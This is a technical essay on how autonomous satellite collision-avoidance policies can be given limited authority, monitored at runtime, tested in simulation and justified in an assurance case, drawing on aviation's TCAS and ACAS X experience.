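Under the policy in this example, the better option is to descend 400 meters. If the message is right, the satellite ends up 300 meters below the fragment and Pc falls to 7 in a million. If the message is wrong, the satellite was already 300 meters below the fragment and ends up 700 meters below it. The descent takes about a third more propellant than the climb, but it lowers the risk in both cases, so the system can choose it without determining whether the message is right.

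When a system's authority narrows, it can lose the freedom to choose a burn but keep one that someone approved in advance for use when data are bad. The system should design that burn and have it screened while its data are still good, then store it on board. The stored burn needs its own expiry time, because other satellites may move into the path it would put the satellite on.

Sometimes no such burn exists. Suppose two sources disagree, one placing the fragment 100 meters above the satellite's path and the other 100 meters below, so that Pc is 3.7 in 10,000 under both. If the satellite has time to climb 400 meters, it would clear both positions. If it has time to climb only 100 meters, climbing raises Pc to 6.1 in 10,000 if the first source is right and lowers it to 0.8 in 10,000 if the second is. If the sources are equally believable, the average is 3.4 in 10,000, which is little improvement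 for the propellant used.

A very large uncertainty has a similar effect. In the stale-data example, where the predicted miss was 500 meters and the standard deviation σ was 1,000 meters, a shift of 1,850 meters was enough to make the conjunction safe. If σ is 5,000 meters, the same shift lowers Pc by only about a tenth, because the fragment is almost as likely to be at the satellite's new position as at its old one.

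A safe burn may also not exist, either because the thrusters are too slow to move the satellite clear in time or because the other satellite might move to either side. The system may still be able to turn its satellite edge-on, which it can do without knowing on which side the other object will pass. Beyond that, it can only report the remaining risk and hand over to a person early enough that they might still find better data.

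### A worked permission envelope

A permission envelope is the set of maneuvers that an operator has approved in advance for a system to carry out on its own, and the conditions under which it may do so. The envelope below is for the research satellite. Its values are illustrative, and the operator would have to derive real ones from the satellite's thrusters and orbit and from past prediction errors.

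Some limits apply at all times. The system may not change the satellite's speed by more than 5 centimeters per second without approval, make more than two unsupervised burns a month, or choose a path that passes near a crewed spacecraft. Within those limits, its permission depends on five conditions:

| Time since last observation | Covariance | Other object | Link | Time to commitment point | Burn permitted without asking |
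|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 24 h | Sound | Debris | Working | Any | Any screened burn |
| Under 24 h | Sound | Debris | Down | Any | Stored burn |
| Under 24 h | Sound | Can maneuver | Working | Any | Screened burn, after the other operator has accepted that this satellite will move |
| Under 24 h | Sound | Can maneuver | Down | Under 2 h | Stored burn that is safe whether or not the other satellite moves |
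| 24 to 48 h | Sound | Debris | Either | Under 2 h | Stored burn that leaves the region where the debris could plausibly be |
| Under 48 h | Doubtful | Debris | Either | Under 2 h | Stored burn that lowers the risk under every available estimate |
| Any other combination | | | | | None: monitor, order tracking if possible and call an operator |

A covariance is sound if the stated uncertainties match the object's past errors and the sources agree. The link is the satellite's connection to the ground, and if the other object can maneuver, its operator must also be responding. The commitment point is six hours before closest approach. A stored burn counts only if it passed screening within the past eight hours.

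The conditions can combine in 48 ways. The system may burn in 13 of them. It may design a new burn in only four of those 13, and may use only a stored one in the other nine.

A system should treat any object that might be able to maneuver as if it can. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. Many were probably harmless, and the figure comes from a company campaigning for more data sharing. SpaceX also says that its satellites encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026 and that only about half of the operators shared flight paths. So an operator often can't learn another satellite's plans, even when both satellites have working links.

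Suppose a sensor last observed a piece of debris 40 hours before closest approach. At 30 hours, the data are 10 hours old and the system may make any screened burn. It waits for better tracking, but stores a fallback burn and has it screened again every eight hours. At 16 hours, no new observation has arrived and the data are a day old, so the system may no longer choose freely among screened burns. It orders tracking and calls an operator. At eight hours, nobody has answered, and the system may make only the stored burn.

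The system also needs a rule for when to make that burn. Old data can make Pc misleadingly low, so the system compares the maximum probability with the threshold instead. With a combined radius of 10 meters and a predicted miss of 500 meters, the maximum probability is 1.5 in 10,000, which exceeds the threshold, so the system burns. If σ has grown to 1,000 meters, moving the satellite 2,500 meters farther from the debris's predicted position puts it three standard deviations away and lowers Pc to about 6 in 10 million. A burn six hours ahead needs a speed change of about 4 centimeters per second to move the satellite that far.

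At the limit of 5 centimeters per second, the satellite can shift about 3.2 kilometers in six hours. That is enough to move it three standard deviations away if σ is below about 1.2 kilometers. If σ is larger, no burn within the envelope is safe for this conjunction, and the system has to hand over. An operator can calculate before launch how often its satellite would have no safe burn.

A system should regain permission to act alone more slowly than it loses it. It should first wait for a new observation, not just a new message, and check that observation against the earlier prediction. Eurasia Review recommends the same discipline after any loss of authority, because restarting a process doesn't show that anyone has understood what went wrong.

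The envelope would be more useful if other operators could read it. *Beyond Do No Harm*, an interview published by the space technology vendor Kratos, proposes that every autonomous system in shared orbits should have a registered profile of its authority. If satellite B's operator knew that satellite A could make only one particular burn after losing its link, the operator could plan a path that was safe whether or not A made that burn.

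### Runtime assurance

A complex policy, especially a learned one, might propose a burn outside its envelope or wait too long to use a fallback. Runtime assurance guards against this with a separate monitor that checks the policy as it runs and can switch control to a simpler one that engineers have verified.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of such methods, describes its parts as a high-performance controller that engineers may not be able to verify fully, a backup that always has a safe command ready, and a monitor that checks for imminent violations of the safety limits. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) applies it to drones. Each controller calculates its own command from the same sensor data, and a decision module chooses which to use.

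On a satellite, each cycle could work like this:

1. The complex policy proposes an action, which may be a burn or a further wait.
2. The backup policy supplies its own action, here the stored burn.
3. The monitor checks that the proposal is inside the permission envelope.
4. It then predicts what would happen if the satellite followed the proposal until the next check and the backup policy from then on.
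5. If the satellite would stay safe, the monitor lets the proposal through. Otherwise it switches to the backup policy now.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the prediction in step 4, which looks one interval ahead and then assumes the safety controller takes over. This prediction catches cases where waiting is harmless now but would leave no time for the backup to work.

With older data, the monitor has to take control earlier. For the satellite with stale data, a fallback maneuver of 5 centimeters per second needs about 2.4 hours to move it three standard deviations away if σ is 600 meters, and 4.6 hours if σ is 1,000 meters. In the second case, a monitor that runs every ten minutes can leave the complex policy in control until about 4.8 hours before closest approach. A monitor that runs only when a new screening arrives, every eight hours, may have to switch to the fallback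 as early as 12.6 hours before closest approach, because its next check would come too late.

The arrangement protects the satellite only if the monitor detects the problem, the switch happens in time, and the fallback is safe to start from the satellite's state at that moment.

Detection is the weakest of these in satellite collision avoidance. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. A monitor that uses the same biased message as the policy will approve the same bad burn. The monitor needs other information to check against, such as the time of the last observation, a second tracking source or the object's history of errors.

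A safe fallback is also harder to find in orbit than on the ground, where a robot can usually stop. A satellite that does nothing continues on its current path, which may be the dangerous one. A stored burn that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today because another satellite has moved.

The guarantee depends on the backup and the decision module working correctly, so engineers have traditionally focused verification there. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup, so the backup can be a neural network too. They proved the architecture safe and tried it on groups of robots and F-16 aircraft. In the F-16 study, neural networks provably prevented collisions, with the checks blocking the unsafe commands they sometimes gave.

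This is good evidence that a simple monitor can contain a controller nobody fully understands. The evidence is weaker for satellites, because such a proof holds only for the motion and measurements its model assumes. Aircraft can measure each other's positions many times a minute, while a satellite may wait hours for a new estimate of a fragment's orbit. Engineers could prove a satellite safe only for cases where the fragment is inside the uncertainty region described by its covariance, so the proof doesn't apply if the covariance is wrong.

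### Approval, veto and advance approval

Many people would feel safer if a person approved every burn. SpaceX's July 2026 report covers 207,152 avoidance maneuvers over 182 days, so approving each one would have required a decision about every 76 seconds. At five minutes per decision, four people on duty around the clock could keep up, and SpaceX could easily pay for that.

A five-minute approval adds little, though. ESA's analysts needed hours for each alert that called for detailed follow-up. Five minutes is enough to check that a burn is small and has passed screening, which software does just as well, but not to investigate a suspicious orbit. Someone who approves a hundred sound plans in a shift is also prone to automation bias, and a storm could put hundreds of decisions in the queue at once. Oktenli's objection to having a person approve every small correction therefore holds at this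 scale.

In aviation, pilots should react to a TCAS instruction within five seconds. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, which argues for additional cockpit equipment, cites an unnamed study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. Satellite operators normally have far more time, so the comparison applies mainly to warnings that arrive in the last hour.

Under a veto, the satellite carries out the burn unless someone stops it. This takes less attention than requiring approval, but the more important difference is that if nobody responds, the burn goes ahead under a veto and not under approval. An operator can therefore choose between them for each class of maneuver by asking whether it would be worse to burn on a false warning or to stay on course when the threat is real.

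A veto also has to arrive in time. Eurasia Review divides the response into detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked, and says all four steps must fit in the time available. Suppose a satellite contacts the ground every 90 minutes. If an operator needs 10 minutes to notice a bad plan and 30 to decide, the order may wait 90 minutes for the next contact and the confirmation another 90, for a total of 3 hours and 40 minutes. If the satellite burns three hours after it sends down its plan, the operator can't rely on the veto. The relevant figure is the longest delay, because a short average can hide cases in which the order comes too late.

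The order to stop must also cancel pending burns wherever they are stored. Suspending the planning software on the ground doesn't cancel a fallback maneuver stored on the satellite. Operators of the Starling experiment could shut off the automated system, and a test of any such switch should check whether it also cancels commands already on board.

Approving classes of maneuvers in advance lets the system handle routine cases and leaves unusual ones to people. Oktenli would preauthorize small, reversible adjustments that keep a satellite in its assigned position. He would ask for stronger evidence, coordination or fresh human approval for larger deviations, maneuvers near protected regions, burns that seriously interrupt the mission, and cases where another operator's intentions are unclear. If one in a hundred of Starlink's maneuvers needed this extra scrutiny, a decision would come up about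 every two hours, and an analyst could spend an hour on each.

This seems the best of the three arrangements for a large fleet. Its weakness is that people make the judgment months before the conjunction, so a badly drawn class can cause the same mistake many times before anyone checks. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 essay on automated military and commercial space systems, argues that when systems act at machine speed, the only governance is what someone specified before the crisis.

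That essay calls for records that would let a reviewer reconstruct each automated decision: what the system observed and how confident it was, which options it considered and how it scored them, which software version was running, and what authority the system claimed. For a satellite, the last item would be the row of the envelope that permitted the burn. An operator could then count how often its satellites used each row and withdraw any row that repeatedly led to burns that later tracking showed were harmful. The version number matters because a class approved for one version of a policy may be wrong for the next, so the operator should review the envelope whenever the policy, its forecaster or its thresholds change.

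## Testing the whole policy: simulated encounters, induced risk and flight records

Each of the earlier tests introduces one fault, such as a late message or a broken link, and checks how the policy responds. A policy could pass all of them and still create more collision risk in ordinary use than it removes. To check for this, engineers have to run the policy through a realistic mix of encounters and compare the number of collisions with and without it.

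Aviation engineers have worked this way since the 1980s. The best-documented recent example is ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to succeed TCAS, the system aboard both planes at Überlingen. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how ACAS X works and how its developers tested it.

ACAS X keeps its forecaster separate from its policy. The forecaster, a tracking module, estimates where the other aircraft might be and gives the policy a set of possible situations, each with a weight. The policy is a large table that lists a penalty for every instruction the system could give the pilot, for each combination of relative altitude, climb rates, time to closest approach and previous instruction. The software averages the penalties over the weighted situations and chooses the instruction with the lowest average. Testers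 can therefore skip the tracking module and give the policy exact positions, which rules out bad data as the cause of any collision in the test.

The developers calculated the table by working backward from closest approach, with a large penalty for a collision and small ones for alerting the pilots or reversing an instruction. When two planes are at nearly the same altitude and still some way apart, it is often best to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. When a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would prevent it, the system gives no instruction.

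### Encounter models and the risk ratio

Engineers need realistic encounters to test a policy in simulation. For ACAS X they used an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are near each other. Researchers extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They fitted probabilities to the speeds, altitudes, turns and climb rates, and preserved correlations such as the tendency of planes at higher altitudes to fly faster.

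The model has two parts. One generates the starting situation, and the other generates the changes from each moment to the next. Together they can produce millions of plausible encounters that never happened.

The simulation is a closed loop. The system gives an instruction, the simulated pilot responds after a few seconds, the plane changes course, and the system makes its next decision from the new positions. Engineers run the same encounters with and without the system and calculate

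risk ratio = collision risk with the system / collision risk without it

In practice, analysts count near mid-air collisions, in which two planes come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, so counting them gives more events to analyze. In earlier simulations, TCAS cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by an estimated factor of about 8 when one plane had it and about 62 when both had it and their pilots followed its instructions (risk ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.016).

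Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce some of the FAA's comparisons between TCAS and a late version of ACAS X:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, radar-based model (6 million encounters) | 2.18 | 1.74 | −20% |
| The same, second set (75 million encounters) | 4.36 | 3.63 | −17% |
| The same, third set (100,000 encounters) | 411 | 187 | −54% |
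| Alerts, counted by aircraft (293,101 encounters) | 252,656 | 121,267 | −52% |
| Reversed instructions (same encounters) | 1,029 | 556 | −46% |

ACAS X reduced both near-collisions and alerts, which is hard because the easiest way to prevent more collisions is to alert more often. But the safety improvement ranged from 17 to 54 percent depending on the set of encounters. A risk ratio for a satellite would depend just as much on the conjunctions its engineers chose to simulate.

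### Collisions that the system causes

Suppose a set of simulated encounters produces 100 collisions without the system. With the system, 12 of those still happen, and 3 happen in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is

(12 + 3) / 100 = 0.15

The 12 are unresolved collisions and the 3 are induced ones. The ratio counts both kinds equally, so a policy with 15 unresolved collisions and no induced ones would get the same seemingly good score of 0.15. But the two kinds have different causes and remedies. An unresolved collision may have been unavoidable, or the policy may have acted too late. An induced collision means the policy moved a safe satellite into danger, so a larger or earlier burn of the same kind might increase the danger.

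The two numbers also change differently when the policy moves to a new setting. Unresolved collisions depend on how many real threats there are, and induced ones depend mostly on how often the policy moves a satellite that was safe. Suppose the example covered 100,000 encounters, and the policy goes on causing 3 collisions per 100,000 while real threats become rarer:

| Collisions without the system | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
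|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 3 | 3.12 |

In the last row, the satellites would be safer without the system. The ratio exceeds 1 when there are fewer than about 3.4 real threats per 100,000 encounters. This matters in orbit because nearly all conjunctions are harmless, and an operator that lowers its threshold makes many more burns in conjunctions that would have ended safely.

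Three induced collisions are also too few to estimate the average precisely, because a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 could plausibly produce that count. Engineers should therefore run enough simulations to produce many more induced collisions, and examine each one to find its cause.

### Checking every entry in the table

A simulation covers only the encounters it generates. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead checked every entry in one prototype's table.

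First they worked out a safe region for each instruction, meaning all the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows that instruction can't have a near-collision. They used a computer theorem prover to prove that the regions were correct for two planes flying straight courses. They could then check each entry in the table with arithmetic, without simulating the flight, by testing whether its positions and speeds fell inside the safe region for its instruction.

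The table had 648,591,384,375 entries. If pilots took three seconds to react, 97.7 percent of the entries were either safe or had no instruction that the method could prove safe. In the remaining 2.3 percent, about 15 billion entries, the table gave an instruction outside the safe region although a provably safe one was available.

Most of these entries are less alarming than they sound, because the method assumed that a pilot would follow the first instruction indefinitely, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. In a longer 2017 version of the work, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for one later instruction, and the number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on what they assumed about pilots. Checking the table took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

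In some counterexamples, ACAS X induced the near-collision. In one, two planes are 20 seconds from passing each other. The first is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the second is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither pilot does anything, the first plane passes about 560 feet above the second. ACAS X instructs the first pilot to stop climbing. The first plane levels off after gaining about 70 feet, the second descends 500 feet, and they pass about 30 feet apart vertically.

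The developers had already found this behavior in their own simulations and were correcting it in a later version. In a similar case, they traced the fault mainly to a poor estimate of when the planes would meet horizontally. The policy had exact positions and speeds during the check, so better sensors wouldn't have prevented the failures.

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates between the entries in its table, and they didn't check the interpolated values. They also left out turns, coordination between two equipped planes, and encounters with more than one intruder. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later extended the proofs to an intruder that maneuvers. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses one of the original ACAS X models to show how a proof can carry over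 when engineers rewrite the model, which would be useful for any regularly updated policy.

### Searching for the likeliest failures

Lee and colleagues looked for failures instead of trying to rule them out. Their method, adaptive stress testing, lets a learning algorithm control the chance events in a simulation and rewards it for causing a near-collision by the likeliest route. In simplified form, the algorithm maximizes

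score = E + Σ log p

where E is a large bonus if the planes nearly collide and minus their closest distance if they don't, and p is the probability of each chance event along the way. Without the second term, the algorithm would find absurd failures, such as a pilot who suddenly dives at another plane. In these tests the chance events were the pilots' own steering when they had no instruction to follow.

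The algorithm searched each of 100 two-plane encounters for a way to make an ACAS X prototype fail, and it succeeded in 18. It succeeded in 25 of 100 three-plane encounters. These figures aren't failure rates, because the algorithm sought out failures and most of those it found were extremely unlikely. Ordinary random simulation found no near-collisions in the same computing time.

The researchers found that few near-collisions had a single cause. In a typical one, the planes crossed in altitude during the few seconds before a pilot reacted, while turning toward each other. Some three-plane failures came from the way ACAS X coordinates planes. It coordinates them in pairs, so a plane can receive contradictory messages from the other two. Normally, a plane that receives contradictory messages stays level and the others go around it. In these cases, all three planes received contradictory messages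 and got the same vertical instruction. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They started from 2,700 encounters in the search for failures of each system, and found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X, from 10 starting situations, and 39 that happened only with TCAS, from 22. Some of the ACAS X failures happened because it alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alerts. A new system can therefore lower the overall risk and still do worse than the old one in some encounters.

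Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X without access to its internal workings. The FAA gave them compiled software, and their testing algorithm controlled only the simulator's random numbers. A satellite operator could have its policy tested in the same way without revealing how the policy works.

### Neural-network versions

The ACAS X tables are large, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in much less memory. A network that reproduces the tables imperfectly could give a wrong instruction, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study of how to certify such networks, warns that this could send a plane toward the intruder.

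These networks have become a standard test for verification software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes 45 of them, each with 300 neurons in six layers. The software has to prove or disprove ten properties, which makes 186 problems because some properties apply to all 45 networks. Early attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

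A proof of this kind gives a yes-or-no answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower limits on how often a network gives an unsafe output, such as "clear of conflict" when it should give a warning. These limits are closer to what someone approving a policy needs, provided the calculation weights inputs by how often they occur in real encounters.

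Even small networks can be hard to verify. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller*, a set of slides, describes a controller with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The method proved about 12 percent of the critical regions safe (21,400 of about 185,000). The rest may also be safe, because the method deliberately overestimates how far the planes might move.

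The properties are also narrow. One property might require the network to advise a climb whenever the pilot is flying level and the intruder is below. A network could satisfy every such property and still have a poor risk ratio, because none of them measures how a whole encounter ends.

### What doesn't carry over to orbit

Regulators require TCAS or its equivalent on most large passenger planes, and manufacturers build it from logic published by the standards organizations RTCA and EUROCAE, so a tester who simulates two equipped planes knows what software both are running. But satellite operators write their own policies, use different thresholds and usually keep the details private, so a tester has to guess how the other satellite will react.

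Coordination between planes is also automatic. If both planes are equipped, the one with the lower transponder address chooses its maneuver first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The other must then choose a compatible maneuver. No such rule applies to satellites, and many operators can't be reached.

Encounter data are much scarcer for satellites than for aircraft. Even ESA's database has only 30 conjunctions that ended at or above the usual maneuver threshold. Katz and colleagues say engineers have to rely on expert judgment for new types of aircraft with little flight data. Satellite engineers would have to do the same for the rarest and most dangerous conjunctions.

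Motion is easier to model in orbit. When a satellite isn't firing its thrusters, physics mostly determines its path, so engineers don't need months of radar data to know how it moves. The difficult parts to model are the errors in the data and the behavior of other operators.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation for satellites

A satellite campaign should begin by replaying old messages, which takes few resources and uses real data. Replay can show how many burns a year the policy would have ordered, whether its decisions would have come in time, and whether it mishandles unusual messages. But the replay has to stop at the policy's first burn.

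Replay can also expose a poor simulator. In the study by Ferrara and colleagues, the trained policy used less propellant in total than a 24-hour rule on synthetic conjunctions, but more on historical ones. If the ranking of two policies reverses like this, the simulated conjunctions probably differ from real ones in a way that matters, and engineers should find out how before trusting the simulator.

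The closed-loop simulator needs its own encounter model. One part would generate the geometry, the sizes of the objects and the errors in their estimated orbits. The other would then generate when sensors observe the objects, how the atmosphere changes and when other satellites maneuver. Large orbit errors should be more common than in a Gaussian distribution, as LeoLabs found in its own data.

The simulation should include every cataloged object near the satellite and continue for several days after a burn, because a burn may create a conjunction that nobody sees until the next day. It should also model many satellites at once, so that one satellite's burn can make another's forecast wrong and cause a second burn.

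Existing studies fall short of this. *Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance under Communication Constraints* lets two satellites react to each other, but its policies aim for a miss distance, and it leaves a version based on collision probability (Pc) to future work. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* lets only one satellite move.

Most simulated conjunctions would be harmless and teach engineers little. If the policy left a risk of 1 in a million per conjunction, it would take about 100 million random runs to produce 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate the risk to within roughly 10 percent. Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous conjunctions more often than they occur and then correcting for it:

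weight = how often the case occurs / how often the simulator draws it

If a dangerous type makes up 1 in 10,000 real conjunctions but half of the simulated ones, each simulated case of that type gets a weight of 0.0002. This weighting works only if engineers know how common the dangerous type is. If it is ten times as common as they think, their estimate of its contribution to the risk will be ten times too low.

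### Combined faults and rare failures

The earlier sections describe 15 single-fault tests. Those faults can be combined into 105 pairs and 455 triples. With four sizes or timings for each fault, there are 1,680 two-fault cases and 29,120 three-fault cases. A simulator can run all of them, even with thousands of conjunctions per case.

These combinations matter because the response to one fault may depend on something that another fault has disabled. Under the permission envelope in the previous section, suppose the satellite loses its link to the ground 12 hours before the commitment point:

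- If its data on a piece of debris are fresh, it can make its stored burn at any time before the burn's screening expires, eight hours after the last check.
- If the data are over 24 hours old but the link still works, the ground can keep screening the stored burn again, and the satellite can make it in the last two hours.
- If the link is down and the data are old, the satellite has to wait for the last two hours, but by then the screening has expired. It may not burn, and it can't call an operator.

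The envelope handles either fault alone but fails when both happen. The designers could fix this by letting the satellite burn before the screening expires, or by accepting an older screening when no newer one is possible. Either change would allow some burns that the envelope currently forbids, so it would need its own tests.

Engineers shouldn't treat the faults as independent when estimating how often they occur together. A solar storm can make data stale, cause many satellites to maneuver and overload the analysts at the same time. If each of these happened independently on 1 percent of days, all three would coincide about once in 2,700 years, but if storms cause them, they might coincide in every large storm.

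Adaptive stress testing could then search for combinations of events that nobody thought to list. The algorithm would control tracking errors, message arrival times, link outages and other operators' burns. Its score would increase with the true Pc at closest approach and decrease when it used unlikely events. Engineers should also run the new policy beside the operator's current procedure and look for conjunctions in which only the new policy fails. They should search three-satellite conjunctions separately, because operators coordinate in pairs.

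A search that finds nothing doesn't show that the policy is safe. When the ACAS X search ended without a near-collision, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one.

### Hardware, silent running and limited flight use

After simulation, engineers should run the policy on the real flight computer, connected to simulated sensors and thrusters. This can reveal problems that a desktop simulation misses, such as a calculation that takes too long, a clock that drifts, or a canceled burn that remains stored after the computer restarts.

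During the development of ACAS X, crews also flew 279 scripted encounters, always with enough separation to stay safe if the system failed. The flights uncovered performance problems and gave the engineers data to correct their simulations. An equivalent test for a satellite would be to send it a message about an imaginary piece of debris and let it make a small, screened burn. Engineers could then compare its actual path with the planned one.

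In silent running, the policy receives live data alongside the human operators and records what it would do, but it can't command the satellite. This tests the policy on real messages, delays and faults without risk. When the policy and the operators disagree, engineers should check both against later tracking data, because the operators may be wrong.

Silent running can't show what the policy's own burns would have led to, because the satellite follows the operators' decisions. It also takes a long time, because high-risk conjunctions are rare. At 600 to 800 kilometers, a satellite has about 1.1 conjunctions a year with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 one day before closest approach. An operator with 20 satellites would wait four and a half years for 100 such conjunctions. Silent running is therefore better for finding unnecessary burns and late decisions than for measuring collision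 risk.

The last step is limited flight use, in which a few satellites maneuver only to avoid debris, using fresh data, and an operator has time to stop each burn. In the later ACAS X evaluation, pilots flew with the system across the United States for nine months, mainly to check that its alerts were acceptable. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

Evidence should still be collected once the system is in use. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X gives an avoidance instruction, it automatically broadcasts the details, which researchers and regulators collect. These records showed that many TCAS alerts came from a mismatch between its logic and the way controllers arrange traffic, which helped the ACAS X developers reduce unwanted alerts. Satellites could likewise broadcast each burn they make on their own, with the data it was based on and the permission that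 allowed it.

### What to measure

Engineers should compare every policy with never maneuvering and with the operator's current procedure, using the same simulated conjunctions. In the table, true Pc is the collision probability calculated from the simulator's correct data.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Residual risk | True Pc that remains in the original conjunctions, divided by the total with no maneuvers |
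| Induced risk | True Pc that burns add, in original or new conjunctions, divided by the same total |
| Needless maneuvers | Share of burns in conjunctions whose true Pc was already below the operator's threshold |
| Propellant | Total per satellite per year, including burns to return to the assigned orbit |
| New conjunctions | Number above the threshold that appear on the new path within seven days and weren't on the old one |
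| Response to faults | Share of fault tests that end in a safe burn, a timely handover, a correct decision to stay, or a failure |

If a burn raises the risk of an existing conjunction, the original risk counts as residual and the increase as induced, so the first two measures add up to the risk ratio. In the earlier example with ten conjunctions, the policy that burned at once without screening had a residual risk of 0.005 and an induced risk of 0.498. The policy that waited and screened its burns had the same residual risk and no induced risk. The total alone would show that the first policy was worse, but not that screening would remove the extra risk.

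A maneuver that proves needless may still have been reasonable given the data at the time, so the share of needless maneuvers needs careful interpretation. A policy that produces no needless maneuvers probably waits too long or fails to act on real threats.

### What a clean flight record can show

Even among aircraft, collisions are too rare to test an avoidance system by counting them. Large jets collide about once in 650 million flight hours, and the world's fleet flies about 75 million hours a year, which works out to about one collision every nine years. There would almost certainly have been no collisions during the nine-month evaluation of ACAS X, however good or bad the system was.

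Starlink's record is much larger, with 207,152 avoidance maneuvers in six months. Suppose none of them ended in a collision and each was an independent trial with the same chance p of failure. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of maneuvers. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

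For 207,152 maneuvers, the bound is about 1.4 in 100,000, nearly 50 times Starlink's maneuver threshold of 3 in 10 million. To show that the risk per maneuver is below that threshold, SpaceX would need about 10 million maneuvers without a collision, which would take 24 years at the current pace. If one collision occurred, it would need almost 16 million maneuvers, or 38 years.

The clean record is an assumption, because SpaceX's account of the maneuvers gives the number of burns but not how each one ended. The same filing lists at least three satellites still in orbit that SpaceX had removed from service and could no longer contact. The list gives no causes, and nothing in it suggests a collision. But a small fragment might disable a satellite without leaving any other sign, so anyone citing a record of zero collisions as evidence has to investigate such losses first.

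The maneuvers also aren't independent. Ten objects caused 13,541 of them, or 6.5 percent, and four of the ten were satellites of one company, Satellogic. If an operator's position data have a consistent bias, every maneuver to avoid its satellites may share that error. Starlink satellites of one type may all run the same software, a solar storm affects them all at once, and one burn can make another necessary. If, in an extreme case, maneuvers succeed or fail in groups of 100, the record amounts to about 2,070 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.4 in 1,000.

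An average can also hide the risk in rare conditions. If one maneuver in 1,000 took place with a broken link or badly outdated data, the record contains only about 207 such maneuvers. Even if none of them led to a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate in those conditions is 1.4 percent.

A record without collisions may not show that maneuvering helped. By the earlier calculation, if every maneuver had responded to a risk exactly at Starlink's threshold, the satellites would have had a 94 percent chance of avoiding any collision without moving. The record is stronger evidence that maneuvering helped if many of the real risks were above the threshold.

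Near misses would provide more evidence. For objects with a combined radius of 10 meters, a pass within 100 meters is about 100 times as likely as a collision, as long as the position errors are much larger than 100 meters. But tracking often can't confirm such a pass, because two reconstructions of the same orbit can differ by more than 100 meters.

Failures that don't end in a collision are easier to count. SpaceX reported 22 events in which a satellite didn't reduce its risk as far as intended, or about one for every 9,400 maneuvers. A simulation of the same policy should produce such events at a similar rate and for similar reasons, including website outages and poor tracking of newly launched satellites. If it produces them only a tenth as often, it is leaving out something that goes wrong in practice, and its estimate of collision risk is probably too low.

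## Building the assurance case for independent execution

An assurance case explains in writing why an operator's test results justify letting a satellite fire its thrusters without human approval. Those results might include a simulated risk ratio, several thousand fault tests, a year of operation in shadow mode and a few dozen practice burns. The case is laid out so that a critic can challenge each part separately.

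A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the stored burn lowers the risk when the fragment's data are 40 hours old". The evidence might be 10,000 simulated conjunctions with data that old. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, perhaps because the simulator took its tracking errors from the fragment's own history. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that air drag next year will behave as it did last year. Engineers often draw these parts in Goal Structuring Notation, where each claim branches into smaller claims until every branch ends in evidence.

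A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Suppose the claim is that the stored burn never raises the collision risk, and the evidence is 10,000 simulated conjunctions. A run in which the burn raised the risk would contradict the claim directly. If the runs used an old version of the software, they would not support the claim, although it could still be true. If every run assumed quiet solar weather, the results would be sound but would not cover solar storms.

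### The top claim

For the research satellite at 600 kilometers, the top claim could read as follows. Within its permission envelope, the policy leaves less total collision risk than the operator's current process, and its own burns add no more than 1 percent of the risk the satellite would face if it never maneuvered. Both statements hold under each listed fault. In the measures from the test campaign:

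residual + induced (policy) < residual + induced (current process)

induced (policy) ≤ 0.01

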